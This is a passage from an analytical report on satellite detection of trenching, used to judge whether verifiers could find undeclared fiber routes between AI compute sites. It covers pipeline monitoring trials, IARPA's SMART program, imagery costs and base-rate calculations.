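Taleb and colleagues, two of whom work for Orbital Eye, say the system has a "baseline performance" of about 90% when it is first used in a new region, but they don't explain what that percentage measures.

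### Digging near Dutch pipelines

An earlier Orbital Eye test gives some evidence about recall because it compared satellite detections with helicopter reports. *Pipeline Integrity Management from Space* (Ridder, 2016) describes the test, which monitored part of the western Netherlands for eight months in 2014 and 2015. Ridder was Orbital Eye's managing director, so the company was reporting on its own product.

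The company had planned to use Sentinel-1, but the satellite wasn't yet operational. It used TerraSAR-X instead, a German radar satellite with a resolution of about 3 meters in its standard mode. Software compared the strength and phase of the echoes in successive images. Only six images were available, 22 to 66 days apart, whereas helicopters flew over the pipelines every three weeks.

Along about 90 km of pipeline route, a satellite and helicopters together detected activity at 152 places. The satellite detected 134 of them (88%), and the helicopters detected 80 (53%).

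The 88% isn't a true recall, because the total of 152 leaves out any work that both methods missed. Ridder compared the detections with the Netherlands' central register of planned excavations, but he doesn't say how many registered excavations neither method found.

The helicopter reports give a better estimate of the detection rate. The satellite missed 18 of the 152 places, so it must have detected 62 of the 80 that the helicopters reported, or 78%. This rate is probably still too high for short jobs, because a helicopter that comes every three weeks also misses many of them.

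Ridder examined 14 helicopter reports that had no matching satellite detection. Ten described work that had probably started and finished between two satellite images. Two were false alarms by the helicopter observers, and the other two were longer jobs that the satellite had missed. More frequent images would help catch short jobs, but a crew plowing in cable might still come and go between two images.

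Precision is harder to judge. No other source reported 43 of the satellite's 134 detections, but 33 of those belonged to a large pipeline extension that the helicopter observers should have reported. The other ten, about 7% of the total, are unconfirmed, though some may have been real.

This test is closer to a search for fiber than most, because it covered a long, narrow corridor and included excavations. But the operator already knew where its pipelines were, so the software did not have to search outside that corridor. The pipeline extension was also much easier to detect than fiber construction, since pipeline crews often disturb a strip tens of meters wide.

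Pipeline companies have since run larger trials. According to Orbital Eye, the Dutch gas network operator Gasunie monitored nearly 700 km of pipeline for six months in 2023, but Orbital Eye's summary gives no detection rate. In Britain, the gas network SGN compared the service with its existing patrols. According to a summary published by the Energy Networks Association, the trial was a success, but the data were unreliable under certain conditions and there were problems with image quality. The summary doesn't include the number of excavations the satellites missed.

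Some pipeline operators trust satellites enough to depend on them. The manager of a pipeline corridor between Rotterdam and Antwerp has replaced its weekly helicopter patrols with continuous satellite monitoring, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *LSNed replaces weekly routine helicopter patrols with continuous satellite pipeline monitoring*. Fluid Handling's *Orbital Eye wins contract for satellite monitoring of pipeline networks* reports that an American operator has made satellites its main monitoring method.

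These decisions suggest that satellites can compete with helicopters on cost and usefulness. They don't show that satellite detection has high recall, because an operator could reasonably switch to a cheaper method that misses as much as the old one. Another company, Satelytics, says its software can detect trenching. *Seeing the unseen*, a GPS World article by its chief executive, gives no recall or precision figures and describes ground checks as essential.

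### IARPA's search for large building sites

IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded a broader test of automated search. IARPA's *SMART* describes a program to find and monitor changes such as heavy construction and crop growth in images from several satellites. Five teams competed to design the software, including one led by the American software company Kitware, according to its *GeoWATCH Overview*.

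Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, in *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, describe the program's four image sources:

| Source | Pixel size | Typical time between images |
|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m in color, 15 m in black and white | 15 days |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m in the sharpest bands | 5–10 days |
| WorldView | 30–50 cm in black and white | 1–6 months |
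| Planet | 3–5 m | 1 day |

In its first phase, the program looked for construction of large buildings such as factories, shopping malls and apartment blocks. A site had to cover more than 8,000 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field. The rules excluded roads, bridges and tunnels unless they were part of a building project. Teams had to distinguish this excluded work from the target construction, so they had good reason to train their software to ignore it.

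The minimum size of 8,000 square meters would exclude most fiber trenches. A trench 30 cm wide would have to be 27 km long to reach it. The 6-meter strip that Zayo's machines were to use would reach it after 1.3 km, but would look more like roadworks than a building site. Goldberg and colleagues don't mention utility trenches in their lists, but a correctly detected trench would presumably count as a false alarm.

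The program's sites also remained active for about two years on average. Crall, Greenwell and colleagues (2024), in *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images*, explain how Kitware's system took advantage of this. Before its first search, the software merged a year of images from each satellite program into one by taking the median value of each pixel. This removes clouds and other brief disturbances, but also brief construction.

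If a pixel has 40 clear images in a year, a change generally has to appear in more than half of them to affect the median. A scar that lasts two months would appear in only about seven, so it would leave little or no trace in the merged image. The software also discarded any patch smaller than 7,200 square meters. It examined 2-meter resolution images only of places that had passed this first search, so it would not examine a trench that the first search had missed.

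Even for large building sites, the published scores are modest. The program measured searches with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 score alone doesn't show how many sites a system misses. A system with 43% precision and 43% recall has an F1 score of 43%, but so does a system that finds 90% of sites with 28% precision.

In *WATCH*, Greenwell, Crall and colleagues tested an earlier version of Kitware's system using only free Landsat 8 and Sentinel-2 images. Their best model averaged an F1 score of 43.1% across 17 regions, with regional scores from 0 to 71%. False alarms covered an average of 2.5% of the ground. The same model's best score on a test set was 48%.

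Later systems may be better. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the team exceeded its targets by the end of the program's second phase, but gives no figures. BlackSky also built a model for the program, and *Smartflow* (McVicar, Avant and colleagues, 2025) shows examples of sites the model found, but not its scores.

Greenwell and colleagues also tried their model on a different task, which gives some idea of how well it might work on trenches. The task used pairs of Sentinel-2 images in which people had marked several kinds of urban change, including new roads and demolished buildings. The model classified 95% of pixels correctly, but its F1 score was only 8%. Most pixels hadn't changed, so a model could classify nearly all of them correctly while missing most of the changes. Retraining the model on the new task raised its F1 score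 to 43%.

Someone could similarly retrain one of these systems to look for trenches. Kitware says the program also tested the detection of short-lived events such as festivals, so the software isn't limited to buildings. But a retrained system still couldn't detect a trench that the images don't show, and retraining would require many examples of trenches with known dates. Even for large buildings, Goldberg and colleagues found that official construction databases were often incomplete or inaccessible, so their annotators had to search years of Google Earth images by hand.

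The program's methods are better suited to the AI compute sites at the ends of a link. A large data center takes many months to build, so it closely resembles the sites in the test.

### Tests on other narrow lines

Software can also map unofficial roads, seismic lines and military trenches, but these are usually easier to detect than a fiber trench. An unofficial road may carry traffic for years, and soldiers usually leave their trenches open. A 6-meter-wide seismic line fills 60% of the width of a 10-meter pixel, while a 30 cm fiber trench fills 3%.

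The farm drains in the Ohio study described earlier are closer in width to fiber conduit. The table compares that study with the other tests. The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tests.

| Test | Target | Pixel size or resolution | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracking wells | Well sites, much wider than a trench | Probably 10 m | 90% | 85% |
| Dutch pipelines | Work near a known pipeline | Probably about 3 m (radar) | 78% of places reported by helicopter | About 93% of detections had other support |
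| Power lines near Paris | Work within 30 or 50 m of known lines | 5–15 m, then 30–50 cm | Not measured | 95% after analysts' review |
| SMART, free images only | Building sites over 8,000 m² | 10 m and 30 m | Not given separately (F1 43%) | Not given separately (F1 43%) |
| Farm drains in Ohio | Pipes about 10 cm wide | 30 cm | 97% of patches with marked drains | 87% of flagged patches |

Results from sharp images and from frequent ones also can't simply be combined. The drainage software was used on 30 cm images of lines that can reappear for years, while fiber crews' work may be visible for only a few days or weeks. A pipeline-monitoring project listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, was based on this problem. According to its proposal, detecting short-lived digging requires images that are both sharp and frequent, and no single satellite mission could supply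 them.

### Geospatial foundation models

Newer software that uses geospatial foundation models may be less limited by the lack of labeled trenches. These models are neural networks that have learned general patterns from a very large collection of satellite images, usually without human labels. They convert each image or patch of an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its contents. Software can then look for change by comparing a place's embeddings over time, with few or no labeled examples.

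*WATCH* (2026), which shares a name with Kitware's system but addresses a different problem, applies this method to archaeological sites. The researchers used embeddings from several foundation models to estimate the month when someone disturbed a site. They had 117 sites where the month was known. The best method without labeled training data identified the correct month for 55% of disturbances, and another was within three months for 92.5%.

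This is evidence that foundation models can help date a disturbance. An analyst who already suspected digging along a particular stretch of road could use a similar method to search stored images for the month it began. But the software started with known sites, so its recall doesn't show how many disturbances it would find in an area where the sites weren't already known. An error of three months would also be nearly as long as the 15 weeks the whole job took in the earlier 100 km example.

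Foundation models weren't clearly better than older methods either. The researchers found that hand-designed measurements were still competitive, especially for choosing the exact month with the help of some labeled examples.

Narrow lines may be especially hard to detect with embeddings. Suppose one embedding summarizes a patch of 16 by 16 Sentinel-2 pixels, or 160 meters on each side. A 1.5-meter-wide strip of bare soil across the patch would cover less than 1% of it, so a change in the crops could easily have a larger effect on the embedding. Smaller patches and sharper images would help, but would require much more computing per square kilometer.

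Other researchers are combining satellite data with large language models, which might help analysts interpret a sequence of detections. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) tests this idea on the SMART construction data, so the sites are still larger than 8,000 square meters. Neither this work nor the archaeological study tests a foundation model on utility trenches, so their results don't show how well such a model would find new fiber.

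## Could software flag an undeclared route between two AI sites?

In most tests of automated detection, software has either monitored a known corridor or searched for large building sites. But a verifier who suspects that two AI compute sites are sharing a training run knows both ends of the cable and not the path between them.

### The search area

Suppose the sites are 100 km apart. A builder can bend the route around towns and hills, but every extra kilometer costs money. If the route is at most 30% longer than the straight line, every point on it must satisfy:

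distance to first site + distance to second site ≤ 130 km

These points fill an ellipse 130 km long and 83 km wide, with an area of:

π × 65 × √(65² − 50²) ≈ 8,500 square kilometers

This area is about the size of Crete. The 30% limit is an assumption. A 10% limit would shrink the area to about 4,000 square kilometers, and a 50% limit would expand it to about 13,200. The area grows with the square of the distance between the sites. Microsoft's linked sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin are about 1,100 km apart, so a 30% limit would give an area of more than a million square kilometers.

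Even at 250 square kilometers a day, a skilled analyst would need 34 working days to review one set of images of the smaller ellipse, so software would have to do most of the review.

### What the images cost

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering the ellipse once with sharp images would cost about $127,000.

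That price may cover only existing images. In its January 2026 price list, the image reseller LandInfo (2026) charges $15 per square kilometer for an existing 50 cm color image from Vantor's satellites and $25 for a new one. Prices also vary by seller. SkyFi's *Pricing* (2025) lists new images at 31 to 50 cm for $12.

The table applies these list prices to the 100 km example. The last column assumes one pass every two weeks for a year, because a fresh scar in farmland may last only a few weeks.

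| Images | Price | One pass | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ellipse, new 30 cm (LandInfo) | $32.50 per km² | $276,000 | $7.2 million |
| Whole ellipse, new 50 cm (LandInfo) | $25 per km² | $212,000 | $5.5 million |
| Whole ellipse, new 31–50 cm (SkyFi) | $12 per km² | $102,000 | $2.6 million |
| Whole ellipse, new 1.5 m (LandInfo) | $3.50 per km² | $30,000 | $770,000 |
| Whole ellipse, new 3 m radar (SkyFi) | $1,150 per scene of 50 × 30 km | $10,000 | $270,000 |
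| Whole ellipse, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | Free | $0 | $0 |
| 5 km around each site, new 50 cm (LandInfo) | $25 per km² | $3,900 | $102,000 |

The radar figure assumes nine scenes fit neatly over the ellipse. A large customer could probably negotiate discounts, but some conditions raise the price. LandInfo's standard order for new Vantor images allows up to 15% cloud cover, and lowering the limit to 5% adds $20 per square kilometer. SkyFi charges an extra $24 for priority on its $12 images.

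A year of new 50 cm images would cost about $5.3 million, which is the price of burying 100 km of fiber at Epoch AI's rate. A government could afford that for one suspicious pair of sites, but 20 sites form 190 possible pairs. Many of the pairs' ellipses would overlap, which would reduce the total cost.

Tip and cue, starting from the free Sentinel images, costs much less than buying new images of the whole ellipse. The smallest order for new images is 25 square kilometers, so each place would cost $625 for Vantor images from LandInfo or $300 for SkyFi's. Checking 42 places once would cost between $13,000 and $26,000. Above about 340 separate places, buying the whole ellipse would be cheaper.

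However, tip and cue would miss any trench too faint for the free images. Images with 1.5-meter pixels might be a reasonable compromise. A strip of bare soil 1.5 meters wide could fill a whole pixel, and a pass costs about a seventh as much as one at 50 cm.

Watching only the ground near the sites is the cheapest way to use sharp images. Two circles with a radius of 5 km, one around each site, cover 157 square kilometers, so a verifier could photograph both every week for a year for about the price of one pass over the ellipse. A trenching crew would take more than two weeks to cross a circle, but a plowing crew would need only two or three working days, so weekly images might miss the crew and show only the scar it left in the soil.

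### Hundreds of innocent trenches

Most new trenches in the ellipse would have nothing to do with AI. Assuming a rate of 0.1 per square kilometer a year, crews would dig about 850 a year there for water, gas, drainage, power or ordinary communications. If software could rule out 95% of these because they are too short, too wide or run the wrong way, about 42 a year would still look like possible routes.

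Suppose there is a 10% chance that a secret route exists, and an 80% chance that the software flags it if it does. The chance that any one candidate is the secret route is then about:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 42) ≈ 0.2%

The numerator is the expected number of secret routes on the list, and the denominator is the expected number of candidates. All four inputs are assumptions, so the table shows what happens when they change.

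| Assumptions | Innocent lines a year | Innocent candidates | Chance that a candidate is the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 850 | 42 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 innocent lines per km² | 85 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 1 innocent line per km² | 8,500 | 424 | 0.02% |
| 2% look like a route | 850 | 17 | 0.5% |
| 20% look like a route | 850 | 170 | 0.05% |
| 50% chance that a route exists | 850 | 42 | 0.9% |
| 30% chance of flagging the route | 850 | 42 | 0.07% |
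| 0.01 lines per km², 2% look like a route, 50% chance that one exists | 85 | 2 | 19% |

The 80% chance of flagging the route is probably too high if the builder is careful. Blauw, Hoefsloot and Ižold, in *Satellite-Based Monitoring of Short-Duration Groundworks on Pipelines*, note that one-day excavations leave little trace, and that car and helicopter patrols rarely identify them unless they pass during the work. They expect satellites to do better because satellites pass more often. However, a fiber crew may spend less than a day at every spot along the route.

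A list of 42 weak candidates could still be useful if inspectors could check them all. If every candidate turned out to be innocent, the chance that a secret route existed would fall from 10% to about 2%. But there is only an 8% chance that the first search included a secret route, and even then inspectors would visit about 41 innocent sites as well as the real one.

### How much digging is there?

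The figure of 0.1 lines per square kilometer can be compared with records of real digging, because many places require or encourage people to check for buried utilities before they dig. The table divides the recorded totals by approximate land areas.

| Place | What the figure counts | Total | Per km² a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2025 | Requests to mark buried utilities | 1,683,654 | 16 |
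| Netherlands, 2022 | Notices of planned or emergency digging | 839,217 | 25 |
| United Kingdom, published 2020 | Estimated digs of all kinds | 4 million | 16 |
| United Kingdom, published 2020 | Utility searches for linear highway projects | About 47,000 | 0.2 |

The Virginia total comes from Virginia 811 (2026), which people in the state must notify before digging. The total is about 160 times the assumed rate, but many requests are for small jobs such as fences. Long jobs also generate many requests, because Virginia 811 (2023) advises crews to split continuous work, such as laying pipe or main cable, at each intersection.

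Still, installing conduit was the most common reason for a request in 2025, and installing fiber was second. If a fifth of all requests were for conduit or fiber and an average job needed ten requests, both of which are guesses, Virginia would have about 0.3 new conduit or fiber lines per square kilometer a year. Virginia 811 attributes much of the fiber work to government funding for rural broadband and expects heavy demand at least through 2026 and possibly until 2028. A verifier would get more false alarms during a broadband boom, and the additional ones would look the most like a secret route.

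The Dutch figure comes from *Beleidsevaluatie WIBON* (van Mil, van Schelven and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the country's law on preventing damage to buried lines. The number of digging notices given each year had nearly doubled in a decade. The total excludes digging done without notice, because no data exist on it.

The last row is closest to the number needed. Global Highways' *Underground UK asset searches jump 18%, according to LSBUD* (2020) reported that 13% of 360,000 searches for highway projects were for linear works. Some projects may have needed several searches, but the figure leaves out digs that nobody searched for and work unrelated to highways.

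The assumed 0.1 lines per square kilometer therefore looks low for settled countryside, though it may be too high for a desert. At 0.3, the ellipse would contain about 127 innocent candidates a year, and the chance that any given candidate was the undeclared route would fall to 0.06%.

Satellites also record a lot of activity besides digging. *How can we optimise our assets and practices through innovations?* (Jackson and van den Berg, 2023) describes the trial for the British gas network SGN, in which Orbital Eye's system detected about 120 events in six months along 150 km of pipeline in Scotland. It missed some relevant events, partly because they were short or small. If the system watched 30 meters on each side of the pipeline, it detected about 27 events per square kilometer a year. At the same rate, the ellipse would have more than 200,000 events a year, and software would have to dismiss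 nearly all of them before a person looked.

### Matching candidates with declared work

Records of planned digging could clear many candidates. In the Netherlands, a crew giving notice of digging outlines the area, and software could check whether a new scar falls inside that outline and appears at about the right time. San Francisco Public Works' *Large Utility Excavation Permits* is a similar machine-readable list. It covers excavations of at least 1,000 square feet (93 square meters), which a trench 30 cm wide would reach at about 310 meters long.

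The benefit depends on how complete the records are. The table starts from the 42 innocent candidates and assumes that the secret route has no matching record.

| Innocent candidates cleared | Left | Chance that a remaining candidate is the route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 0.2% |
| 62% | 16 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 4 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.4 on average | 16% |

The 62% row reflects the British estimate that people did 38% of digs without first completing a detailed search for buried utilities. In the United States, failure to notify the local 811 center was the leading cause of reported damage to buried utilities in 2024, at about 25%, according to Utility Contractor's *CGA DIRT Report Highlights Concerning Levels of Damages to Buried Utilities*. That figure is a share of damage, not of digs, so it doesn't measure how complete the records are. But it shows that careless builders also fail to leave records,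 which makes a missing record weak evidence of a treaty violation.

A cheating government could also create a false record, such as a permit describing the route as rural broadband. If there were a 50% chance that it had done this, and the software cleared every line with a permit, then clearing 90% of innocent candidates would leave each remaining candidate with only a 1% chance of being the route. The software should therefore accept a permit only if it matches the line's length, dates and apparent type. A new communications line leading to an AI compute site should get a closer look even if its permit is valid.

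An agreement could make matching easier by requiring builders to declare new long-distance conduit near AI compute sites before they dig. Virginia already requires at least three business days' notice before any digging. With similar notice, a verifier could order an image for the day the work starts.

### Joining broken sightings into a route

Cloud cover, gaps between images and buried sections would leave the software with scattered pieces of a route. Taleb and colleagues don't say that the system tested near Paris joins alerts from different places into a line. A program that did this could start with least-cost routing, which planners use to choose paths for pipelines and power lines.

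The program would divide the ellipse into about 850,000 squares, each perhaps 100 meters on a side. It would assign each square a construction cost, low beside a highway and high across rock, a river or a town. It would then calculate the cheapest path from each site to every square. The sum of a square's two path costs is the cost of the cheapest route through it. Squares with totals close to the lowest would form a corridor, much like the original ellipse but measured in dollars instead of kilometers.

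The program would score a new scar inside that corridor higher than one outside it. It should probably still keep the scars outside, because a builder who wants secrecy may pay more to cross a forest or government land.

Software could also use roads as a clue, because long-distance fiber usually follows them. Favoring lines beside roads would filter out many farm drains, but water mains, gas pipes and ordinary broadband cables follow roads too.

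The program could also check whether the dates of two scars are consistent with a single crew trenching from one to the other. If the scars are 12 km apart, a crew trenching 400 meters a day would need 30 working days, so a gap of about six weeks would fit. Scars that appeared two days apart could still belong to the same route, because several crews can work on it at once.

Jackson and van den Berg describe a case in which Orbital Eye's system detected roadworks near SGN's pipeline but didn't report them because they were outside the 30-meter limit. SGN counted this as a missed event, and Jackson and van den Berg concluded that the system should also report work moving toward the corridor.

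Unrelated trenches will sometimes line up by chance. Suppose the program joins two scars if the second is in a strip 10 km long and 200 meters wide ahead of the first, and appeared within a chosen five-week period. If 0.1 unrelated scars appear per square kilometer each year, the strip would contain about 0.02 of them from that period. Starting from all 850 scars, the program would find about 16 accidental pairs a year, but an accidental chain of three only about once every three years. At one unrelated scar per square kilometer a year, it would find about 1,600 accidental pairs and 300 accidental chains of three a year.

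The real route may not produce enough sightings to stand out. In the earlier example with 20 stretches, an observer saw only two on average. To join sightings that far apart, the program might need to allow gaps of 30 km and periods of 15 weeks. Even at the lower rate, it would then find about 25 accidental three-sighting chains a year. These estimates assume digs are spread randomly, but real digs cluster along roads. A long broadband project would also form a chain, which would be a real cable route unrelated to AI.

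### Checking both ends

A stronger test is whether new lines appear at both sites. Under the original assumptions, a circle of 5 km radius around each site would contain about eight innocent new lines a year, of which 0.4 on average would look like part of a route. The chance that both circles would contain at least one of these route-like lines in the same year is about 11%.

Suppose also that the software has an 80% chance of finding a real route at each end, and that the two chances are independent. Suspicious lines at both sites would then raise the chance that a secret link exists from 10% to about 44%. This is much more useful than a list of 42 candidates at 0.2% each, although it doesn't show which line is part of the link.

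The test works only where there is little other digging. With ten times as many unrelated lines, which is plausible around a growing campus, both circles would nearly always contain one that looked suspicious, so finding them would leave the estimated chance of a secret link at about 10%. A builder could also drill the last 5 km at each end, which would take one rig about 33 working days per site at 150 meters a day.

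The table separates the steps that someone has tried from those that are proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Scan a known corridor in free images, then order sharp images of changes | Tested near Paris |
| Group repeat alerts from one place | Tested near Paris |
| Compare detections with a register of digging | Done afterwards in the Dutch pipeline test |
| Use least-cost routing to narrow the search | Established for planning new lines, proposed for finding hidden ones |
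| Join scattered scars using roads, direction and dates | Proposal |
| Look for matching new lines at both sites | Proposal |
| Find a route when neither site is known | Proposal |

### Following a tip or checking a declared route

A tip can improve the odds far more than better software can. Suppose an informant says that a crew laid secret conduit somewhere in a 10 km by 10 km area during a given three-month period. At the original rate of digging, that area would have 2.5 innocent lines in that time, and only about 0.13 would look like the route. If the tip has a 50% chance of being correct and the software has an 80% chance of flagging the real line, a flagged line has about a 76% chance of being the route. With ten times as much digging, the chance would still be 24%.

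New images of the area at 50 cm resolution would cost $2,500 from LandInfo. If a tip gives a precise location, existing images can cost less. SkyFi sells them at 31 to 50 cm resolution for $8 per square kilometer, with a minimum of 5 square kilometers, so one image of a stretch of road could cost $40.

Tips could also come from accidents. Based on figures from van Mil and colleagues, crews damaged data cables in the Netherlands about 26,000 times in 2022. A secret cable missing from the official maps would be easy to hit, and the crew that cut it might report it. An inspector could then use stored images to find out when it was buried.

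Checking a declared route is also much easier than an open search. A strip 130 km long and 5 km wide covers 650 square kilometers. LandInfo sells new 40 cm images from South Korea's KOMPSAT-3A for $18 per square kilometer, with a minimum width of 5 km, so one pass would cost $11,700. Pipeline companies already monitor long routes this way. Fluid Handling reports that one American operator's contract covers about 3,700 miles (6,000 km) of pipeline.

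Images could confirm that a builder dug roughly where and when it said it would, but not how much conduit it laid. Analysts could also use declared routes to test the software. If they ran it without giving it the declared locations, the share of routes it found would be an estimate of its recall in that terrain. That estimate would probably be too high for secret routes, because honest builders have no reason to hide their work.

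### When the sites are unknown

A verifier who knows only one site lacks the second point needed to draw an ellipse. A route of up to 130 km could end anywhere within a circle covering about 53,000 square kilometers. Imaging the circle once at $25 per square kilometer would cost $1.3 million, and the circle would contain about 5,300 unrelated new lines a year. It would make more sense to watch the ground near the known site and follow any suspicious trench outward.

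If both sites are unknown, the search could cover a whole country. In a country of 1 million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, one pass would cost $25 million at the same price. At 0.1 innocent new lines per square kilometer, the country would add 100,000 a year, and 5,000 of them would look like possible routes.

It would also be much harder to tell whether a route ended at AI compute sites. An analyst might list large buildings with strong power connections, but 200 such buildings would form 19,900 pairs. Some pairs would have ordinary new cable between them, or unrelated trenches that happened to line up.

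A verifier would do better to look for the sites first, using the size of their buildings, their power lines and other intelligence. Small sites, such as the 6-megawatt data centers in the earlier example of a split training run, would still be hard to find. A trench could lead an analyst to one of them, but only if the analyst already had some other reason to follow that trench among thousands.
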